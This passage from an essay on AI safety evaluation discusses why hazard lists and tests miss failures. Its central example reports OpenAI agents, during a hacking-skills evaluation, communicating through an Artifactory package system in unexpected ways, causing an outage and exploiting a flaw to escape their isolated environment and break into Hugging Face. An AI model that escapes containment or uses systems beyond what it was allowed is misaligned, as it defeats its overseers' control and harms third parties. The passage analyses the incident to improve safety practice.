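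OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concedes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and that tests designed for short tasks may miss failures in longer ones. It concludes that developers must combine testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier one.

The second incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring its agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment, so it had clearly anticipated the need to contain them. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the containment failed. In May, agents used Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, to communicate with one another in a way the company had not expected. They compromised the same system in early July and caused an outage.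 Agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to leave the isolated environment and break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation problem (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had therefore listed escape as a hazard, but not escape by this route. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company also missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The events in May and early July were early examples of agents using a shared system in ways nobody had authorised. Such examples can change a classifier, a rule or an agent's permissions only after somebody recognises them as hazards and acts on them.

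Each incident proves that at least one list was incomplete, but neither shows how incomplete such lists usually are. Failures that existing tests catch rarely become public, and failures that nobody notices never do, so a handful of published incidents can't show how often the lists miss a hazard. Both accounts also rest largely on what OpenAI chose to examine and disclose. Nobody ran a version-space learner, so the incidents don't show that one would have done better, and its features might have left out the same hazards. Tests built from these failures can show whether a later model repeats them, but not how it will behave in situations nobody has thought of. Developers could better estimate how often the lists miss hazards by recording, for every failure they find, whether an existing rule or test already covered it.
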